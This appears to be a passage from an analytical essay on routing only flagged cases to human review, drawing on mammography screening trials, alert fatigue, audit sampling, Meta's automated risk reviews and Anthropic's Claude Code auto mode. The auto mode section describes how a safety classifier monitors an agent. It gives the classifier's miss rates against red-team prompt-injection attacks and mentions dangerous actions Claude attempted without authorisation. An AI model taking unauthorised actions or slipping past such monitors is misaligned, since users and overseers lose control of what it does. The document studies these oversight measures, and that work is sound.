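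Because inquiries usually follow failures, it is hard to tell which features of a review caused it to fail. Hardy testified that the Challenger teleconference resembled discussions before many earlier flights. If he was right, sceptical managers and unfinished data had also preceded successful launches. Finding haste in nine out of ten failed reviews doesn't show that haste caused the failures if nine out of ten successful reviews were just as hasty. Michigan's review has less of this problem because it re-examined sound penalties as well as wrong ones, although it left out accusations that investigators had dismissed.

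Investigators also depend on witnesses who may remember events differently or want to defend themselves. Of two NASA managers on the first call with Thiokol, at 5:45 p.m., one heard a recommendation to delay and the other heard only questions that needed examining. Mulloy testified that the O-ring problem appeared in the review records up to the final meeting, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of it in Challenger's readiness reviews.

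An organisation that investigates itself may be lenient. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, criticised the bank's task force for agreeing with the chief executive's view of his responsibility. Michigan's agency and AISI also reported on themselves, though AISI plans an independent review. Outsiders can also start with the wrong expectations. Early press coverage led the sociologist Diane Vaughan to expect misconduct when she began studying Challenger, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. She concluded that people at NASA had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal.

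The important warning stands out once the outcome is known. The night before the launch, the O-rings were one concern among several, including ice on the launch pad and high winds at sea. Allan McDonald, the senior Thiokol representative at the launch site, argued for a delay. Yet he told the Rogers Commission that the data on temperature were "not totally conclusive", although some of them pointed in the wrong direction. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, knew on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had initially opposed it. He said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all the engineers did, but he said this after days of hearing testimony about the seals.

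Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also had the advantage of knowing which part to study. In a fairer test, investigators would give engineers the files from several launches, including Challenger and some that went well, without telling them what happened. They could then count how many engineers would stop the Challenger launch and how many would stop a safe one.

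## Trials of sending selected cases to people

Unlike case reports, a randomised trial can show what would have happened under a different kind of review, because it assigns similar cases by chance to the usual review or an alternative and compares the results. The largest trials of where to direct reviewers' attention come from breast cancer screening. There, the proposal under review is to send a woman home without further tests, which is wrong if she has cancer. A false alarm means recalling a healthy woman for more tests.

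### One radiologist or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether an AI system could select the mammograms that needed a second radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the whole trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

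In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
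| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The increase in cancers found was statistically significant.

The 76 extra cancers can't all be credited to routing, because the AI also helped the radiologists read the mammograms. They saw each mammogram's risk score, and for scores of 8 and above they could switch on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. The clinic also told them to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong. The trial tested these measures and routing together, so it can't show how many of the extra cancers the radiologists would have found with the marks alone.

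Radiologists were also shown the scores, a part of the package meant to influence their expectations. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they wanted to make use of the low-prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers in a group where they knew cancer was common, and to raise fewer false alarms where they knew it was rare.

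The radiologists used their own judgment, recalling only 39% of the women in the highest-risk group despite the instruction. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, since false alarms did not rise, but they warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI once studies have shown it to be safe. Radiologists could also make the opposite mistake, clearing a mammogram too quickly because it has a low score, and this would not raise the number of false alarms.

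### Cancers that appeared between screenings

A count of cancers found at screening leaves out those that everyone missed. To find these, the researchers followed the women for at least two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (82 and 93 cancers).

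The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading. The AI arrangement had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so it stayed within that limit. But the difference could easily be due to chance, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was too small to show an improvement.

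Gommers and colleagues also calculate the catch rate (sensitivity), the share of all known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a significant difference. This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but 420 were known in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The 65 additional cancers raised the AI group's catch rate, while any similar cancers in the control group were still undiscovered and didn't count as misses.

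Some of those hidden cancers will probably be found at a later screening, in which case the AI helped find the same disease earlier. Others might never have made the woman ill, and finding those led only to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless. So most of the extra cancers were probably worth finding, but the evidence is stronger that radiologists could cut their readings by nearly half without a large rise in interval cancers.

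### Less review and no review

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. The trial therefore tested unequal attention, whereas in the accounts department's version of exception routing, nobody looks at 354 of the 400 payments. Lång and colleagues' figures for the first three-quarters of the AI group show what the single readers contributed:

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found |
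|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 |

If nobody had read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, the programme would have avoided about two-thirds of the remaining readings and missed at least those six cancers, 2.5% of the total found. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, or one every 72 seconds, the same pace as the payment reviewer. At that rate, finding one cancer in this group takes about 100 hours. Whether a clinic considers that worthwhile may depend on how many radiologists it has and how long its waiting list is. The decision is much easier for scores of 8 and 9, where a radiologist finds a cancer about every four hours.

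A larger set of old records gives a similar estimate. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied an AI score to 99,489 Norwegian mammograms that radiologists had already read. If the radiologists had skipped mammograms with scores from 1 to 7, they would have had 70.8% less reading and missed 21 of the 688 cancers they had found (3.1%).

Both estimates count only cancers that a radiologist found, so they overstate the share of cancers that the flagger catches. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which examined a sample deliberately rich in cancers, also included interval cancers. If nobody had read the mammograms with scores from 1 to 5, the AI would have cleared 15 of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 74 of the 305 interval cancers. It would have selected 98.4% of the cancers found at screening, but 92.9% of all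 known cancers.

The 74 interval cancers would not have been additional misses, because the radiologists had missed them too, and some may not have been visible at the time. But an accounts department will overestimate its fraud-flagging system in the same way if it tests the system only on frauds it has already caught.

### Mammograms that go past the radiologists

The Spanish study AITIC gave the software more autonomy than MASAI did. In its AI arrangement, the software classified low-risk mammograms as normal by itself, and two radiologists read the others with AI support, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The study included 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024.

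AITIC applied two reading strategies to the same women. Every mammogram also went through ordinary double reading, so two people still read the images that the AI had cleared. If they found a cancer in one of those images, the researchers knew that the AI strategy had missed it. A cancer missed under both strategies would stay hidden until it caused symptoms or appeared at a later screening, and the study's main outcomes were workload, detection and recalls, not interval cancers.

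According to the abstract reproduced by the French cancer institute (Institut national du cancer, 2026), the AI arrangement reduced the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised recalls by 14.8%, more than the researchers had set as acceptable.

Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed the same. If cancers and recalls both rose by about 15%, false alarms must have risen by about 15% too. Some of the extra detection could therefore come from a lower threshold for recalling women. MASAI doesn't have this problem, because its false alarms hardly changed.

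The gain of about 30 cancers is also a net figure, the extra cancers radiologists found in the mammograms the AI sent them minus any lost in those it cleared. A gain of 32 and a loss of two would give the same net figure as a gain of 50 and a loss of 20. A clinic might feel very differently about the second case, because the new system would have missed cancers in 20 women that the old one would have found.

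The results also differed by type of image. Detection and recalls rose only with ordinary digital mammograms. With digital breast tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture from several X-rays, they stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5%. This reduction was close to what an earlier simulation from the same hospital had predicted. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography DBT workload for radiologists*, the simulation used nearly 16,000 old examinations and predicted that radiologists could skip more than 70% of them without finding fewer cancers.

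### Chest X-rays with nothing on them

A chest X-ray can show dozens of problems, so software has to rule out many things before it can call one normal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial system on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists reread the images to establish which were abnormal, revealing misses by the software and in the hospitals' original reports.

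The system correctly cleared 120 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared ten of the 1,100 abnormal ones (0.9%), only one of which showed a critical problem. The original reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal images. But the 120 X-rays were only 7.8% of the total, so radiologists would still have had to read nearly all of them. Automated clearing saves much more work in breast screening because nearly all of the women are healthy, whereas 72% of these X-rays were abnormal. The test was also retrospective, so no patient was sent home based on the software's results.

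In practice, AI still rarely reads mammograms without a radiologist. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI screening tools comparative tables* states that a radiologist always makes the final interpretation, for legal and ethical reasons and because patients prefer it.

### Choosing between the AI and the clinician

MASAI and AITIC used only the AI's risk score to select cases. CoDoC, described by Dvijotham and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, also accounts for how well clinicians perform. It is a form of learning to defer, the approach by Madras and colleagues described earlier.

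CoDoC learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's decision and whether the patient had the disease. It uses these to work out at which scores clinicians were more reliable than the AI. For example, if clinicians did better only on cases that scored between 0.3 and 0.6, CoDoC sends a new case with a score of 0.5 to a clinician and uses the AI's answer for one with a score of 0.1. CoDoC doesn't need the images, so a hospital can add it to an AI system it already has.

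On past UK mammograms, CoDoC would have produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading, missed the same share of cancers, and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. These estimates assume that the clinicians, who had read every case, would decide the same way if they saw only the cases CoDoC sent them. The higher prevalence of cancer in those cases might make clinicians more alert, or they might do worse without ordinary cases for comparison, as Bainbridge warned.

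A German system uses a simpler rule, referring a mammogram to a radiologist when it isn't sure enough of its own answer. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives results for a test on old mammograms:

| | Share of cancers caught | Share of healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI, with unsure cases to a radiologist | 89.8% | 94.4% |

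The AI and the radiologist together did better than either did alone, although the AI was the weaker of the two. This is possible if most of the AI's mistakes are in cases where its confidence is low. The AI could have classified 63% of the mammograms as normal by itself. According to Health Imaging, one of the study's lead authors works for Vara, which makes AI software for breast screening. An independent test would therefore be useful.

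CoDoC does not appear to have been tested in a trial with patients. Clinics have since tested fixed cut-offs on the AI's score, as in MASAI and AITIC. These trials show that routing can work with real radiologists, but not whether a flagger that has learned the radiologists' strengths and weaknesses would do better than a fixed cut-off.

### Advice only when the person and the AI disagree

Routing can also happen after the person has decided. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this kind of routing, in which 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Each participant judged 40 pairs without advice, 40 with the AI's answer beside the photographs, and 40 under a conditional rule. Under that rule, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted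 theirs, and could then change their own.

People did better under both forms of advice than without any. The two forms compare as follows, with some of the figures calculated from Kokje and colleagues' percentages:

| Share of all decisions | Advice always shown | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice they had seen | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong AI answer, seen or unseen | 2.1% | 2.8% |
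| Rejected correct advice they had seen | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |

Showing people the AI's advice only when they disagreed with it more than halved their acceptance of displayed wrong advice, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. On pairs that the AI got wrong, people did significantly worse under this rule. Based on the AI's error rate of about 7.5%, they rejected about 62% of its wrong answers, compared with about 72% when they always saw its advice.

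The reason is that people and the AI sometimes made the same mistake. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant's first answer was wrong too. The two answers agreed, so nothing prompted a second look. In a further 12% of the cases where the AI was wrong, the participant's first answer was right, but they changed it because of the AI's answer.

People also resisted wrong advice better under the conditional rule, partly because they saw it only if they had already given the right answer. Those who found a pair confusing had often given the same wrong answer as the AI, so they were left out of the comparison under this rule but included when advice was always shown. Some of the improvement may be real, since people tend to defend an answer they have given, but the experiment can't show how much. It also included only three wrong AI answers per person under each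 rule, and the participants didn't check faces professionally.

In a separate experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people ask for advice. They did so on 26.5% of pairs. They asked when they were unsure, and then mostly followed the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was again about the same as with constant advice.

The GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used disagreement in a similar way. Two people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, two or three senior readers looked at her mammogram again. This can only add to the cancers the first readers find, because the AI's opinion is never used to clear a mammogram they thought suspicious. The extra review takes time, and a cancer that both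 the readers and the AI miss gets no further check. In the accounts department, the same arrangement would catch a duplicate invoice that the software found and the reviewer missed, but not a forgery good enough to fool both.

### What screening has that most offices lack

In breast screening, readers answer the same question about every case, using the same few views of each breast. In MASAI, all the mammograms came from one make of machine. Tumours also don't change their appearance in response to the scoring, but a fraudster who learns that payments below £10,000 skip review will send an invoice for £9,900. An AI agent may start making new kinds of mistake when its developer releases a new version.

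The researchers had also measured how well the software flagged cancers before they relied on it. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies with the same version had found that 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening, and 45% of interval cancers, had a score of 10. Few accounts departments could give a similar figure for the software that flags their cases. The screening AI also plays no part in producing the cancers, so there is no particular reason for it to overlook them, as there may be when software checks its own drafts.

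Above all, a screening programme eventually learns about many of its mistakes. A missed cancer that keeps growing usually leads to a diagnosis, and MASAI could find those diagnoses through the regional cancer registry within a few years. No such registry exists for payments that should not have been made. Even with the registry, the trial needed about 100,000 women to compare missed cancers, because fewer than two per 1,000 women had an interval cancer.

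These advantages don't remove the need to keep measuring. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The new cases differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to adjust the score at which the AI flagged a mammogram as suspicious. If a clinic had used the old cut-off to decide which mammograms radiologists could skip, it could have left the wrong share unread from the first day.

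## Exception routing in daily use

### Inside Claude Code's auto mode

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides on most of the actions that users previously approved. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode routes actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can compare versions later and undo them. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Users' narrow rules allowing certain commands still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones, such as permission to run any Python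 script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

The classifier is an AI model that works in two stages. The first quickly approves or blocks each action, with instructions to block when in doubt. The second reviews only the blocked actions and reasons through each one before deciding. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. This also means the classifier sometimes lacks context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

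When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. It usually does so or asks the user for permission. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or stops if there is no user to ask.

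The accounts department sends every flagged payment to a person, whereas auto mode returns most flagged actions to the agent that proposed them. The user sees one only if the agent asks or is repeatedly blocked. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had built a prototype closer to the accounts department's system, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. He shelved it when auto mode came out, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article Anthropic published about its customers.

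### What the classifier misses

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had actually attempted without the user's authorisation. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through about nine (17%) of the dangerous ones. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%.

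The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage cuts those unnecessary blocks to 0.4% of ordinary actions but more than doubles the misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the change history.

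The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic to test the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements. The 7% is lower than it would be with entirely new attacks, because Apollo had shown Anthropic some of these so that it could fix the weaknesses. The classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw, where the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in ordinary work, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier.

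A second outside test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, using 72 scenarios and running each ten times. No attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

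### Harm in real sessions

The most direct evidence about daily use is the comparison of flagged sessions mentioned earlier. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7. Auto mode did better at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

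The comparison was not randomised, and users may well have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks every action when a session touches production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. If many people did this in May and June, the manually approved sessions had more opportunities for serious harm, and the gap could have appeared even if both modes protected users equally well. The opposite bias is also possible. Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, so a session in auto mode may contain more actions that could go wrong.

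Anthropic could have settled much of this in August by giving the new default to a random half of new accounts. The rollout it chose may still be useful, because customers on the Enterprise plan kept manual approval as their default at first. Anthropic could compare how harm changed after 14 August among those customers and among users who got the new default, if it graded a random sample of all sessions, not just flagged ones.

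Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although its paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and its classifier caught 89%. The advice is sensible because a person who switches to manual approval for one delicate job sees fewer prompts and expects danger, and both should help. But it is untested, since Anthropic gives no catch rate for reviewers in that situation.

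### Meta's product reviews

Meta reviews new features for risks to privacy and safety. Until 2025, people did almost all of these reviews and had to approve a feature before its release. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of them. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI, listing the risks and what to do about them. The team itself would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would still review some projects, including those with new risks and those where the team wanted more feedback.

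In an accounts department, this would be like letting the person who submits an invoice describe it to the software and then help decide whether anyone should check it. The software would have only that person's description to work from. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that the company judges product teams partly on how fast they launch, and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Even honest engineers will leave a risk out of their answers if they don't realise it exists, for example when a feature lets strangers contact children.

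Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Both accounts could be true, since even a sensitive area has some trivial decisions, but then the outcome depends on how well Meta recognises them. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" in the reporting, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Meta told the association that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

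A few months later, in October 2025, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for product, told staff that replacing manual reviews with a more automated process had made the results more accurate and reliable. His statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the changes had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

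*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) reports that by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most of Meta's risk reviews, while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on novel and high-impact cases. Meta carries out tens of thousands of reviews a year. The AI can also fill in documents for the product team, which may reduce careless omissions. But if the same model drafts the answers and then assesses them, it may overlook the same risk twice. Protti calls the results "clear" but gives no figures. The most useful figure would be the share of automated decisions that Meta's audits found to be wrong.

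Later events at Meta don't show whether the reviews got worse. Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) describes a wider plan to hand employees' work to AI, which Meta partly abandoned in May 2026. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that investigation, mentions a 40% rise in major technical incidents and possible data leaks. It links the problems to AI agents, not the product reviews. Over a year, changes to Meta's code rose by 220% and the number of new or updated features rose by 36%. If the figures cover the same period, incidents per code change fell by more than half, while incidents per feature hardly changed.

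Meta has also automated much of its content moderation, for which some figures are available. It says that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Moderation could have improved on average and still become worse in some languages. Users can appeal when Meta wrongly removes their posts, but no one appeals a wrong decision to release a feature, so Meta may learn of the mistake only after the feature has done harm.

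### When most alarms are false

Hospitals and banks have used exception queues for much longer. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies of prescribing software that warns of drug interactions and similar dangers. Clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. Many of these overrides were probably right, for instance when the patient had taken both drugs together for years. But a doctor who sees mostly false alarms may start dismissing warnings without reading them.

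In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Repeated reminders about the same patient also reduced acceptance, but a heavier workload by itself did not. A hospital may therefore gain more from removing repeated reminders than from giving its doctors fewer patients.

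Most money-laundering alerts are also false alarms. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. That would make 96% of the alerts false alarms, but the true share may be somewhat lower because several alerts can lead to one report.

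In the accounts department, 39 of the 46 payments in the exception queue are false alarms. If months of false alarms reduced the reviewer's catch rate in the queue from 70% to less than 37.5%, the firm would have done better to keep full review.

Auto mode largely avoids this problem, because after a false alarm the agent usually tries again without involving the user. Gusto found a blocked action in about 10% of sessions, which is infrequent enough that users may still pay attention. The risk is that they start approving the agent's requests for permission after a block without reading them.

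### Thresholds that follow the staffing

A firm that can't keep up with its queue can hire more reviewers or make the flagger less sensitive, and the second option is free. Suppose the number of payments doubles to 800 a day, 16 of them wrong, and the firm still has one reviewer. To keep the queue at 46 payments, it has to raise the threshold for flagging. If the flagger is as good as before at telling wrong payments from sound ones, it flags about 66% of the wrong payments instead of 80%. The number of wrong payments that nobody reviews rises from 1.6 a day to 5.4.

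Reviewers would find the change hard to notice. The queue has not grown, each payment still gets about ten minutes, and 23% of the flagged payments are now wrong, up from 14%. A manager who judged the flagger by its false alarms would conclude that it had improved.

US prosecutors described something like this when they charged U.S. Bancorp in 2018. According to the Department of Justice, its subsidiary U.S. Bank had limited the number of money-laundering alerts to what its staff could handle, instead of setting thresholds according to risk. The bank had also tested transactions just below the thresholds, but stopped when the tests kept finding suspicious activity.

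Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how many cases a reviewer can handle in a given period. Once the queue exceeds that limit, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. This rule makes a staff shortage visible as a delay. It will be unpopular with people waiting for payments, so somebody needs the authority to enforce it.

### Reviewers who see only odd cases

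Bainbridge warned that operators lose their feel for a plant they rarely run, and the same applies to anyone who works only on exceptions. New employees may never develop that feel. They will have trouble recognising a consultant's inflated fee if they have seen few ordinary ones.

Mitchell and colleagues survey research on skill loss among people who use AI and other automation, including people who stop questioning fluent answers and experienced programmers who rely too much on an agent when they work in an unfamiliar language. Most of these people use AI for their own work, so the evidence applies only indirectly to people who review exceptions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving a share of decisions for people, which would also provide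 examples for training the AI.

The accounts department could do this by mixing 15 randomly chosen unflagged payments into the queue each day, without identifying them to the reviewer. The reviewer would then have about eight minutes for each payment instead of 10.5, and the share of errors in the queue would fall from 14% to 11%, which might make the reviewer slightly less alert. But the reviewer would keep seeing ordinary payments, and the firm would have checked 300 unflagged ones after 20 working days.

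### Auditing the cases that nobody saw

Checking those 300 payments is a small audit. To be useful, the auditor has to choose unflagged payments at random, because picking the ones that look suspicious only adds a second round of flagging. The auditor also needs independent evidence, such as the original contract or a call to the supplier.

In the running example, 1.6 of the 354 unflagged payments are wrong each day, or about 0.45%. If an auditor checks 300 unflagged payments at random, recognises every error and finds none, the firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰). When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by its size gives a quick estimate of this limit.

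The flagger can miss errors even when a reviewer finds none in a sample of 300. At the true error rate of 0.45%, a sample that size contains no errors about 26% of the time (0.9955³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%). The payment reviewer, who recognises only 70% of errors, would find none about 39% of the time.

Even so, the clean sample could help the firm decide whether to keep exception routing. If 1% of unflagged payments were wrong, about 3.5 errors a day would go out unreviewed. The flagger sends the reviewer 6.4 errors a day, so it would be flagging about 65% of all errors. If the reviewer stops 70% of those, the firm would catch 45% of its wrong payments, compared with 30% under full review. This assumes the firm has measured the other rates accurately, perhaps with planted errors.

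To estimate an error rate of 0.45% to within 0.2 percentage points, the firm would need about 4,300 audits. At an hour each, they would take one auditor more than two years.

A firm can find more errors with the same effort by auditing some groups of payments more heavily. Suppose 54 of the unflagged payments each day scored just below the flagger's threshold, and these contain 1.2 of the 1.6 wrong ones. A random sample of 300 unflagged payments would contain 1.4 errors on average. A sample of 200 payments from the group near the threshold and 100 from the rest would contain about 4.6. To estimate the overall error rate, the firm would have to weight each group's rate by the group's size. The 100 payments from the rest are still necessary because a new kind of fraud may score far below the threshold. But they are too few to find it reliably, so firms should also audit every unflagged payment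 that is large enough to do serious damage.

### Should people approve routine actions at all?

Anthropic argues that automated checks should replace routine approvals, because people asked to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day stop thinking about them. Its classifier matched or beat people on every measure Anthropic tested, and business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Someone then has to review those pull requests, so some of the review work moves to a later stage.

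The best objection to auto mode comes from Anthropic's engineers, who write that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. Auto mode's tests compare its classifier with people answering the existing prompts, many of which are tedious or hard to understand. Users often reject plans, which they can understand, so showing fewer prompts, each explaining in plain words what a command would do to the user's files, might work better than the existing prompts or the classifier alone. A flagger would still have to choose which actions need a prompt, so this objection supports a different kind of exception routing more than a return to full review.

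Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears away the attention and skill that oversight requires, and that developers and employers have a duty to counteract this. They recommend that developers have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or let them review related actions together. They want employers to schedule breaks, plant known errors and stop rewarding reviewers for speed. They also fear a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the agents may learn to make proposals that are easy to skim.

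Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt in time. The experiments described earlier are a bigger problem for their position. Recording an answer first did not improve accuracy when the heart-sound AI failed, and neither forced waiting nor reminders to verify made people reliably better at finding errors. Planted errors did help, but mainly with errors of the same kind. Mitchell and colleagues expect no single measure to be enough and recommend combining several. Some of these measures, such as breaks and separating the reviewer's role from the proposer's, don't depend on how alert the reviewer is at the time. The approach is plausible, but they acknowledge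 that researchers still have to evaluate such measures in practice.

Like Anthropic, they accept automated checks for properties that need no judgement, and limits on which actions require approval. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about how much effort should go into the remaining human reviews.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The promise of human oversight can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public would be able to review that case before the agency went ahead. Under this proposal, Michigan's unemployment agency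 would have had to show that its investigators could recognise a false fraud accusation from only one quarter's wage data, and a small test would have revealed that they couldn't.

Proof can take years, and the old arrangement continues untested in the meantime. The Swedish screening trial needed about 100,000 women and at least two years of follow-up. If only new systems have to meet the standard, a hospital or an accounts department may keep a human review that catches 30% of errors because nobody has tested it. Testing both would be fairer. Reid and colleagues propose a fairly cheap method that puts known errors into the reviewers' normal work and compares what they catch with the results of a careful review that has enough time and resources.

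General-purpose AI agents are harder to test because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. Reid and colleagues report that many of these agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe. One of their suggestions is to treat an agent somewhat like an apprentice, who gets more freedom as evidence of good work builds up. A firm could start by having people review every action and measuring how many planted errors the reviewers catch. It could then exempt one type of action at a time from review, as long as audits of the exempted actions found few errors. The firm would have to repeat at least some of those tests when the developer released a new version of the agent.
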